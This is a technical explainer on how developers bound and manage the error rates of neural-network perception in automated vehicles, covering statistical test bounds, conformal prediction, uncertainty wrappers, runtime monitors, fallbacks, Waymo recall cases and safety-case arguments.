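The binomial bound assumes that every label is correct and every input comes from the ODD. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes labeling errors and inputs from outside the ODD in the calculation. In its example, a network may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs on public roads in Germany, at 99.99% confidence. If nothing else is considered, the network must miss fewer than 149 stop signs in 100,000 independent test images.

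If one label in 1,000 is wrong, every wrong label could hide a miss. Nobody can rule this out, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the network too. Kläs and colleagues therefore add the full 0.1% to the bound from the test, which allows fewer than 64 misses.

The car may also leave the ODD, for example by crossing into France. Developers can't test all possible inputs outside the ODD, so the calculation assumes that the network always fails there:

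$$p_{\text{fail}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

Here p_test is the upper bound from the test and p_out is the share of use outside the ODD, which Kläs and colleagues set at 0.05% in the example. Fleet data can support this figure, but estimating it usually also requires expert judgement. With both corrections, p_test may be at most 0.05%, and the network may miss only about 25 of the 100,000 signs.

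With a limit of one in 200,000, these corrections would decide the result. A label error rate of one in 1,000 is 200 times the limit, so no number of test images could make up for it. The team would have to check the labels much more carefully, or show that the wrong labels do not hide misses.

### A rare condition can dominate the bound

Test signs seldom occur in the same proportions as signs on the road. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, weight every input by the operational profile. They define the generalisation error as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. This equals the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that the general safety standard IEC 61508 already uses. If developers group the inputs into conditions c, with frequency f_c and failure rate p_c, the sum becomes

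$$p = \sum_c f_c\, p_c$$

Suppose a team has tested a network on 99,510 signs across three conditions without a miss, but only ten of the signs were under snow. To bound the total miss rate with 95% confidence, the team can split the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the three conditions and bound the miss rate in each with 98.3% confidence. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) combines its bounds on detection rates in the same way.

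| Condition | Share of signs on the road | Tests, all without a miss | Upper bound on miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 90,000 | 0.0045% | 0.0041% |
| Rain | 9.5% | 9,500 | 0.043% | 0.0041% |
| Snow | 0.5% | 10 | 34% | 0.168% |
| Total | 100% | 99,510 | | 0.176%, or 1 in 570 |

Snow accounts for 95% of the bound, although only one sign in 200 is under snow. Another million tests in dry weather and rain could lower the bound only to 0.168%, but testing 490 more signs under snow, again without a miss, would lower it to about 0.012%.

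Treating all 99,510 tests as one sample would give a bound of one in 33,000. This is valid only if the signs are a random sample from the road, and such a sample would have included about 500 signs under snow. The single bound would then be tighter than the sum of three separate ones, but it would not show how well the network performs in snow. The weighted sum also depends on the share of signs in each condition. If 2% of the signs on a mountain route are under snow, snow contributes four times as much to the sum.

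*CUBICS* (2026) tracks these bounds during operation by updating its estimates of how reliable the system is in each situation and how often that situation occurs. In a simulation with eight situations, it recovered the failure rates that the researchers had set, within its stated uncertainty. For detecting people, the overall success probability was close to the 0.65 expected in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, the probability was only 0.25, and its uncertainty was about a hundred times greater.

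### Bayesian estimates with a cautious prior

A team that has carefully checked its data, training process and network may want those checks to count as evidence alongside the tests. In a Bayesian analysis, the team can state a prior distribution for the failure rate p and update it with the test results. The difficulty is choosing the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that is supposed to express ignorance, about 19,200 tests without a failure give 95% confidence in a rate below one in 10,000, compared with 29,956 without a prior. The team needs about a third fewer tests, even though it knows nothing more about the network. Zhao and colleagues warn that such priors can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent.

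They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only part of a prior, such as an upper limit on the average failure rate or a degree of confidence that the rate is below some value. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the worst result.

Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε = 1 in 100,000, and the limit is L = 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, where passing the tests counts least in the network's favour. It puts the rest just above L, where a bad network is most likely to get through. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the limit is at least

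$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-L)^n}$$

| Prior confidence θ in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Tests without a failure for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method uses cautious assumptions for everything the assessor leaves open but accepts θ as stated. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, so the argument depends on the basis for θ.

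Zhao and colleagues build a safety case around this question. They split the generalisation error into three parts and assign each to a stage of development. Developers estimate the unavoidable part, called the Bayes error, when they define the task and prepare the data. They limit the second part, the approximation error, through their choice of architecture and reduce the third through better training.

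Evidence from each stage supports a prior confidence, and failure-free operation then increases it. For example, Zhao and colleagues use formal verification, which proves mathematically that the network's output stays the same within some distance of a known input. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and are all equally likely. If the verified intervals cover all but a fraction ε of the line, the error is at most ε. The assessor is not certain of this bound, because the verification tool may have a fault or an input within an interval may have a different correct label from the known input. The assessor's remaining confidence in the bound is θ.

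This works for one input but is much harder for a camera image with thousands of pixels. The aviation study by EASA's contractors found that most properties current tools can verify are local, except in some systems with few inputs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that linking other development activities to a number is an open problem and that expert judgement seems inevitable. They had not yet applied the framework to a real system.

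Conservative Bayesian inference still assumes independent tests, a fixed network and an unchanging operational profile. Zhao and colleagues cite a view that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they call for further study. This view seems optimistic for camera images, because a network that hasn't learned a sign tends to miss it in every frame.

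### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction changes the network's output to reach a chosen error rate. Instead of one class, the system outputs a set of classes that should contain the right one. The procedure works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
2. For each of them, calculate a score of one minus the softmax output for the correct class. A high score means that the network gave the correct class a low probability.
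3. Choose a permitted error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, output every class whose softmax output is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 5%, q is the 95th score. If q = 0.7, the set contains every class with a softmax output of at least 0.3. An image with outputs of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 gets one class, and an image with 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 gets two. As slides from the French research institute ANITI (2024) state, the guarantee holds for any black-box model:

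$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 95 with a probability of at least 95%. This holds even if the softmax outputs are badly calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets.

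*Co-GLANCE* (2026) uses such guarantees to decide when a robot should take a closer look. On CIFAR-10, it calibrated the thresholds for 80% reliability on 4,000 images and confirmed them on 6,000 others. The system accepts the predicted class if the confidence is at least 0.6403. Otherwise, it outputs a set of possible classes and sends a ground robot to the object if the set is relevant to the task. For example, when the task is to find a car, it sends the robot for {car, ship} but not for {deer, horse}.

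*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) applies the idea to object detection for robot navigation. The method enlarges every detected box by a fixed margin, chosen so that the boxes contain the real objects in enough of the calibration environments. In new environments, the misdetection rate then stays below a chosen ε, with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data. Each calibration sample is a whole environment, so the camera frames within an environment don't have to be independent. The environments must be independent of each other and come from the same distribution as those in which the robot is used.

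One limit of the guarantee for a safety function is that it is an average over all inputs. If 1% of signs are under snow, the sets can leave out the correct class for all of them and still reach 95% overall, as long as they contain it for 96% of the others. Calibrating separately on snow-covered signs solves this, but only if the team has enough labelled images of them.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 images and α = 5%, about one calibration set in 20 leaves the true coverage of the correct class below 91%. Developers who want assurance about the threshold they will use need either a larger calibration set or a stricter threshold.

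The guarantee no longer holds when the images in use are distributed differently from the calibration images. Suppose one calibration image in 1,000 shows a snow-covered stop sign, and the prediction sets for these signs never contain the correct class. On the winter route, where snow-covered stop signs make up one sign in 20, the share of sets that contain the correct class falls from 95% to about 90%, and nothing in the output shows the drop.

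For very low error rates, conformal prediction needs as much data as the other methods. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in 200,000 takes at least 199,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the threshold falls beyond the last ranked calibration score, so the only valid prediction set is the one containing every class, and a car can do little with that set except stop.

### Uncertainty wrappers

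Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, bound the error separately for groups of similar situations. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced this method, the uncertainty wrapper, with traffic-sign recognition as the example. The wrapper sits outside the network, treats it as a black box and leaves its output unchanged. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

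1. Developers list quality factors that could affect the network, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one, for example with a rain sensor.
2. A decision tree learns to divide the situations into groups with similar error rates. One group could be signs less than 15 metres away in dry weather.
3. A separate, representative set of labelled images supplies the number of errors in each group, from which the developers calculate an upper bound at the required confidence.
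4. In operation, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the group and outputs its bound.

A second model estimates the probability that the car is outside the ODD, for example from its GPS position. *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, gives an illustrative example in which the network reads a speed limit of 50 in three situations. At 99.99% confidence, the wrapper bounds the error at 0.2% in one situation and 1.7% in another. In the third, the bound is 100%, so it provides no assurance.

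*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the wrapper to a series of images of the same sign. The network misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% after ten images. The extended wrapper also uses how many of the earlier outputs agree with the vote and how certain they were. In 65.9% of cases, it bounded the error rate at 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. The car could use the network's output in these cases and drive more cautiously in the rest.

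Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images as if they were independent gave highly overconfident estimates, because darkness or dirt affects every image in a series. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on the test data.

The 0.72% is still less certain than it looks. The calibration images came from only 392 physical signs. Groß and colleagues made 28 versions of each sign's image series with artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects, and used ten images from each version, so every sign appears 280 times. The binomial bound treats these images as independent. The most cautious alternative is to count each sign once, and then even 392 signs without an error would only support an upper bound of 1.7% at the same confidence. All the images also lay inside the ODD, so the study did not test the part of the wrapper that checks whether an image is inside it.

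Each group also needs enough data. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration samples per group, but even 200 samples without an error only show, at 99.9% confidence, that the error rate is below 3.4%. Smaller groups describe the situation more precisely but have looser bounds. With 50 groups, each bounded at 99.9% confidence, the confidence that all the bounds hold is only about 95%.

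Another weakness is that the groups have sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a very different bound from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrians, and random forests were the most promising. All five took more computation than a single tree. They were also harder to interpret, which weakens one of the main arguments for the wrapper, that engineers can read and check its groups.

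The bound is again an average within each group. If nobody lists snow as a factor, snow-covered signs fall into the same groups as ordinary signs and receive the same low bound. The wrapper therefore guarantees more than conformal prediction does only for the conditions that developers have listed.

### Why theory cannot replace the test set

Learning theory offers bounds that need no test set. They limit the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. In the simplest version, B is the number of bits needed to store the weights and m is the number of independent training images. With 95% confidence,

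$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2m}}$$

The bound includes the term B ln 2 because training picks one of 2^B possible networks, and the bound has to hold for all of them at once. With a million training images, the gap depends on the network as follows.

| Network | Bits | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weights of 8 bits | 8,000 | 5.3 percentage points |
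| Large network compressed to 100,000 bits | 100,000 | 18.6 percentage points |
| 10 million weights of 16 bits | 160 million | 745 percentage points |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the last bound contains no information. Reducing it to five percentage points would take about 22 billion images. For a test set, the term with B disappears because the network is already fixed when the test begins. The same formula then gives a gap of 1.2 percentage points with only 10,000 images.

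The experiments for EASA, completed in 2024, fit this pattern. On aviation tasks, the theoretical bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. The study also reports that some measures based on the size of the weights predict worse performance for networks that do better on new data.

Sharper theory tightens the bound on a network's error rate, but not enough to show that a safety limit is met. If a network compresses to 100,000 bits and makes no errors on a million training images, a better formula lowers the bound from 18.6% to 6.9%. That is informative for a large network, but it is still about 14,000 times the stop-sign limit. Networks have kept growing since 2024, which makes the simple bound looser. In 2026, developers of large perception networks therefore still need fresh test data to get a useful limit on the error rate.

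## What is done with the uncertainty that remains in operation?

A test result gives an upper limit on a network's average error rate, but a car has to respond to each image as it arrives. Developers therefore usually put a monitor between the network and the rest of the system. The network outputs a class and an uncertainty estimate, and the monitor compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the car uses the output; otherwise, it checks a second source, such as a map, or switches to a fallback.

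Eilers and colleagues describe such a rule for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error. Each agent k in an ensemble estimates the value Q_k of taking action a in situation s:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_k[Q_k(s,a)] & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a)] < \sigma^2 \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system takes the action with the highest average value if the variance of the agents' estimates is below the threshold σ². Otherwise, a cautious backup policy takes over.

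Eilers and colleagues add that a monitor helps only if it detects the inputs that raise the risk, and does so early enough for the system to reach a safe state. In the earlier stop-sign example, the car had one second, or ten frames, to recognise the sign before it had to brake. A monitor that waits for five suspicious frames uses half of that time.

### When the fallback is itself a hazard

A lower threshold sends more errors to the fallback, but also more correct outputs, and in traffic the fallback can injure people too. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, r_e the risk of severe injury if the car acts on a wrong output, and r_f the risk of severe injury from the fallback. The fallback is the safer choice when

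$$p > \frac{r_f}{r_e}$$

By the earlier estimates, one missed stop sign in 1,000 leads to a severe injury or death. If sudden slowing on a city street does so in one case in 100,000, the car should slow down once the probability of an error exceeds 1%. On a faster road, where the same slowing might do so in one case in 5,000, the threshold rises to 20%, so one fixed threshold can't suit every road. To apply this rule, developers first have to use labelled images to convert the epistemic estimate into a probability of error.

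Injuries from the fallback also count towards the limit for the whole vehicle. In the earlier example, the limit for missed stop signs was 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per sign. If the manufacturer counts injuries from the fallback towards this same limit, the car must not slow down unnecessarily at more than one sign in 2,000, even if it never misses one.

Emergency braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56 metres, so the driver behind has 86 metres to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², that driver needs 109 metres and hits the front car. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind has 180 metres, which is enough. But the front car is then stationary in a live lane, so a better fallback is to slow gently and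 leave the motorway or pull onto the shoulder. This still requires working perception, possibly from the same cameras whose images caused the alarm.

A fallback that is harmless for one car can also cause trouble when a whole fleet uses it at once. Waymo robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power outages in San Francisco, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Cars that run the same software tend to react alike to the same unusual condition.

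The opposite mistake is a fallback that is too weak. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a manufacturer's filing published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The error was in the response, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

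### How detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is. The simplest detectors use the network's outputs, such as the highest softmax score or the entropy. Others use the raw scores z before the softmax, for example in the form

$$S(x) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and raise an alarm when S is low. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 give S = 5.07, while 1, −2 and −3 give S = 1.07. The softmax output is the same in both cases, so S retains information that the softmax discards. It can still fail, because the highest raw score of a ReLU network can itself grow far from the data and make a very distant input look familiar.

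A second type of detector measures distances in feature space, like the distance-aware networks described earlier. To check that a network doesn't give unfamiliar objects the same features as familiar ones, Valentin proposes withholding part of the training data and testing whether the trained network separates it from the rest in feature space.

Detectors based on activation patterns record which units in a layer are active for each training image. Suppose the stored patterns for stop signs are 110010 and 110110, where 1 means active. A new image that the network also calls a stop sign produces 001011, which differs from the stored patterns in four and five places. If developers allow at most one difference, the detector raises an alarm. A higher tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

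Disagreement in an ensemble can also serve as a score, but unfamiliarity is not its only cause. Well-trained agents can disagree about which way a robot should pass an obstacle when either side works equally well. Eilers and colleagues handle this by counting how many agents choose each action and taking the variance of the counts. With ten agents and four actions, the results look like this.

| Agents choosing each action | Variance of the counts | Uncertainty (18.75 minus the variance) |
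|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 18.5 |

The method then subtracts the uncertainty of the most similar familiar situation. If the agents also split 5–5 in a familiar situation with the same obstacle, a new 5–5 split leaves an uncertainty of zero and raises no alarm. The 3–3–2–2 split still leaves 6. Eilers and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world. Finding the most similar familiar situation is much harder in traffic, especially when the input is strange.

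Familiar and unfamiliar inputs often get overlapping scores, whichever scoring method is used. Valentin notes that the overlap is significant for simple detectors, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not detect errors perfectly, and many errors are harmless. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it.

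| Situation | Unfamiliar | Wrong | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network correctly reads a stop sign with a new kind of sticker | Yes | No | No |
| The network takes a carriage for a truck, and the car keeps its distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| The network reads a distant 30 as an 80, and the car speeds up | No | Yes | Yes |
| The network misses a snow-covered stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the first two situations and miss the third. Sharifi and colleagues therefore monitor the danger directly. One of their case studies is an aircraft that taxis along a runway and must stay within five metres of the centreline. A network estimates the offset from camera images. The monitor forecasts the quantity

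$$y = |\text{actual offset}| - 5\text{ m}$$

over the next few moments, using the network's recent outputs, past values of y and conditions such as cloud cover. A value of zero or more violates the requirement. The monitor forecasts a probability distribution and uses its unfavourable end. For example, if the forecast has a mean of −1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, the most likely outcome is safe. But with a normal distribution, the 95th percentile is +0.3 metres, so the monitor would warn.

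This approach needs no access to the network's weights or training data, which helps manufacturers who buy their perception software from a supplier. Of the four forecasting models compared, the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately, with acceptable delay and memory use. The data came from simulations of the aircraft and a lane-keeping car. Since the forecaster is also a trained network, it can be wrong in conditions that the simulations left out.

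### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs include 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector that catches 95% of these raises 95 correct alarms. If it also flags 5% of the other 999,900 inputs, it raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct.

| Familiar inputs flagged | Alarms per million inputs | Correct alarms |
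|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,090 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% |

At ten images per second, the first detector would raise about 1,800 false alarms per hour. Even if the detector checked each stop sign only once, a car that slowed down at every alarm would slow unnecessarily at one sign in 20. That is 100 times the limit of one in 2,000 calculated above.

On difficult data, current detectors cannot even catch 95% of unfamiliar images while flagging only 5% of familiar ones. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal distributions with the same spread, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. The 2026 results reported earlier were lower, at 0.877 for Xu and Fan's module on eye images and 0.886 for the best formula in Wang and colleagues' comparison on ships. Under the same assumption, either detector would flag about half of familiar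 images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Both results are for still images from fixed collections, so performance on a moving car could be better or worse.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the car is. On a winter route where one sign in 20 is unfamiliar, the detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar signs and 5% of familiar ones is right in half its alarms. The car can therefore lower the alarm threshold when a thermometer or the weather service indicates snow. It can also match its response to how reliable the alarm is. After a single weak alarm, the car might only save the image or check the map, and it would slow down if the alarm persisted or a second source confirmed it. A persistent alarm can still be false, as with the advertising board in the earlier example.

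### Redundant channels

A second channel, such as another network or sensor, can catch errors about which the first one is confident. Gansch and Adee recommend redundant architectures with diverse uncertainties, meaning channels that lack different knowledge. Suppose two networks each miss a share p of stop signs, and a fraction β of these misses comes from a gap in the data that both networks learned from. If the other misses are independent, the probability that both networks miss a sign is

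$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With p = 1 in 1,000, both networks miss one sign in a million if β = 0 and one in 5,000 if β = 0.2. A third network trained on the same images would barely change the second rate, because it would miss the same snow-covered signs. A different architecture may change which features a network uses, but it can't add examples that were missing from the training images.

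Developers gain more from a channel with a different source of knowledge. A laser scanner measures shape and distance, a map records where signs stood when it was made, and a network trained on another company's data may have learned from different winter conditions. Each has its own gaps. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that driverless cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, which can be wrong after sudden changes to the road. At roadworks, the map can therefore be out of date just when the cameras have to interpret displaced cones and workers' gestures.

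The system also needs a rule for when the channels disagree. If the car stops when either channel reports a stop sign, it misses fewer signs but responds to false alarms from both channels. If it stops only when both channels report a sign, it responds to fewer false alarms, but it misses the sign if either channel does. A person can act as the second channel when time allows. Infobae reports that remote human operators help driverless cars in ambiguous situations, but that this is not always enough for sudden changes on fast roads.

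### What a fleet records

No threshold can catch an error that every channel is confident about, so manufacturers also have to learn from cars in use. Gansch and Adee describe development as a control loop, where a company observes its cars in the field and corrects both the cars and its model of the road.

The obvious events to record are alarms, fallbacks, hard braking, collisions and interventions by remote operators. These records leave out confident errors that had no consequences, which are the ones developers most need to find. Disagreements between channels reveal some of them, for example when the map shows a stop sign and the camera detects none. Later images reveal others. If the network recognises a sign at 15 metres that it missed at 60, developers can use the later detection to label the earlier frames. They also need a small random sample of uneventful driving to check how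 often all these triggers miss an error.

Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and meet two stop signs per hour. The fleet then meets 20,000 signs a day, and at the limit of one miss in 200,000 it would miss one every ten days on average. At that rate, four or more misses would occur in only about 2% of ten-day periods, so the manufacturer could investigate whenever it counts four in ten days. The count includes only the misses that somebody notices, so if half go unnoticed, the true rate is twice the recorded one.

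After an investigation, the manufacturer can search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, label them and retrain the network, which may take weeks. Excluding the condition from the ODD is faster. Waymo did this on the day of the flood by adding restrictions for times and places where fast roads were at higher risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report.

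### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

A narrower ODD protects people only if the operator can tell where its boundary is. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes a case in which this was difficult.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise signs marking a ramp as closed and drove past them into a planned construction zone. Five cars did the same there on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began updating their software on 16 June. It started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

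According to the report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the second explanation concerns perception, and it is consistent with a gap in what the system had learned about closures. The form's field for the cause is blank, and the report mentions no uncertainty estimate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software's uncertainty was high and the cars drove on anyway, or whether it was low and a monitor would not have raised an alert.

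The remedy addressed both possibilities. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance.

The problem came back in the autumn, when 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards, according to Infobae. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions to reduce exposure to such closures. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV cited an entry by three cars, which its spokesperson dated to 5 November. Waymo then suspended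 freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

The company reported no collisions or injuries from the November construction-zone entries. It also says its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That claim concerns the average over all driving, whereas the DMV based its ban on the danger to workers in construction zones. The published counts don't give a failure rate, because they omit the closures that the cars handled correctly. But the entries recurred after a software update and two rounds of restrictions, so the first remedy was incomplete.

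### A changed network needs new evidence

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review Waymo's corrections once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had failed, and most of the violations had happened after it.

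Retraining can also introduce new errors. Suppose the old network misread 40 signs in a test of 10,000 and the new one misreads 30. If the old network read 15 of those 30 correctly, there are fewer errors in total, but some drivers face a new danger at signs like those 15. Developers therefore have to compare the two versions sign by sign as well as by their totals. They also have to reset the monitor's threshold and rebuild any detector that uses stored features or activation patterns, because retraining changes those features and patterns.

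The statistical evidence also starts again from zero with each update. The fleet of 1,000 cars needs 30 days to encounter the 600,000 stop signs that would support the limit of one miss in 200,000. If the manufacturer updates the network every two weeks, each version encounters only 280,000. If it misses none of them, that supports a limit of about one miss in 93,000.

Replaying recorded drives through the new network is much faster, but the developers must not have used those recordings to train or select it. Replay works well for testing sign reading, because a sign looks the same whichever version runs, but less well for testing driving as a whole. As Sharifi and colleagues note, a network's outputs partly determine its next inputs, so a new version that steers or brakes differently will encounter scenes that the old recordings do not contain.

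## How do the measurements become a safety argument?

Suppose a traffic-sign network has made no confident error on 600,000 independent stop signs. This supports a remaining error rate below one in 200,000 at 95% confidence, by the binomial bound. Before approving the car, an authority will also want to know why these signs are representative of those on the road, who checked their labels, and what the car does when the network is uncertain. The manufacturer answers these questions in an assurance argument, a structured, auditable document that links the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Many engineers call the argument together with its evidence a safety case.

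### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts, and the inference is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. A claim also needs a context. For example, "The remaining error rate is below one in 200,000" has a definite meaning only for a stated ODD, operational profile and camera.

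The broader main claim is that the network meets all its safety requirements within the ODD. No single test can support this, so engineers divide it into sub-claims. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023), a theoretical paper from Fraunhofer IKS, divides it into five and presents the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which lines connect each claim to its context, sub-claims and evidence.

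| Sub-claim | Evidence that developers can offer |
|---|---|
| The safety requirements on the network are complete | Hazard analysis, a description of the ODD, a list of conditions known to cause errors |
| The data are suitable for training and testing | Coverage analysis, label checks, a check that the test set is independent |
| The design can meet the requirements | Ablations, results on similar tasks, tests of the monitor |
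| The trained network meets the requirements | The remaining error rate on fresh test signs, formal verification |
| The car and its manufacturer can deal with errors that appear in use | Tests of the fallback, fleet records, a procedure for restricting the ODD |

The 600,000 test signs support only the fourth sub-claim, and that support depends on the other sub-claims being true. For example, if the requirements omit damaged signs, the network can pass every test and still be dangerous.

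### Uncertainty about the argument

Burton and Herd separate the uncertainty in the technical system, which includes the network's epistemic uncertainty, from "assurance uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. A network may recognise snow-covered signs perfectly, but without labelled pictures of them nobody can show that it does, so the assurance uncertainty is large. If a careful test shows that the network misses 40% of these signs, the network is poor but there is little doubt about the result.

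The true error rate adds up the operational shares q(i) of all inputs i in the ODD on which the network violates its guarantee G. Developers can measure only the share of n test inputs on which it violates some testable criterion C:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i} q(i)\,\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ violates } G\,] \qquad\qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,j \text{ violates } C\,]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The measured rate covers only a sample of the inputs, gives them equal weight even though some are much more common on the road, and replaces the guarantee with something measurable. Burton and Herd call the resulting difference the assurance gap. Nobody can calculate it, because the true rate is unknown.

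Doubts about the argument can outweigh everything the test measured. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument has a flaw, and that the true error rate would then be one in 1,000. If there is no flaw, the rate is one in 200,000. The expected rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.000005 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0001,$$

or about 21 times the limit. Almost all of this comes from the possible flaw, so even a network with no errors in the other 90% of cases would leave the expected rate 20 times too high.

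### Three points of doubt

To find such flaws, Burton and Herd use a method that Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011. Developers add a separate confidence argument wherever the safety argument relies on an assertion about context, evidence or inference. They give reasons to believe each assertion, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why those doubts are too small to cause concern. The claim that the remaining error rate is below the limit raises doubts about context, evidence and inference.

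**Is the context valid?** The safety claim depends on the assumed operational profile, which is how often the car meets each driving condition. If the network makes confident errors only on snow-covered stop signs, and these are four times as common as the developers assumed, the rate of confident errors will be four times their estimate. The manufacturer can support the assumption with weather records and fleet data, or restrict the car to regions where it has good figures for these conditions.

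**Is the evidence sound?** Wrong labels could hide errors, and repeated use of the test set could make the results too favourable. If developers tested the network on a workstation, then removed some of its weights or lowered its numerical precision to fit it onto the car's chip, the 600,000 results come from a different network than the one in the car. Burton and Herd therefore include tests on the target hardware in the argument.

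Even if every result is genuine and every label is correct, the conclusion may not follow, because the calculation may be inappropriate. For example, if the 600,000 images show only 20,000 physical signs, the images are not independent tests and support a limit of only about one in 6,700.

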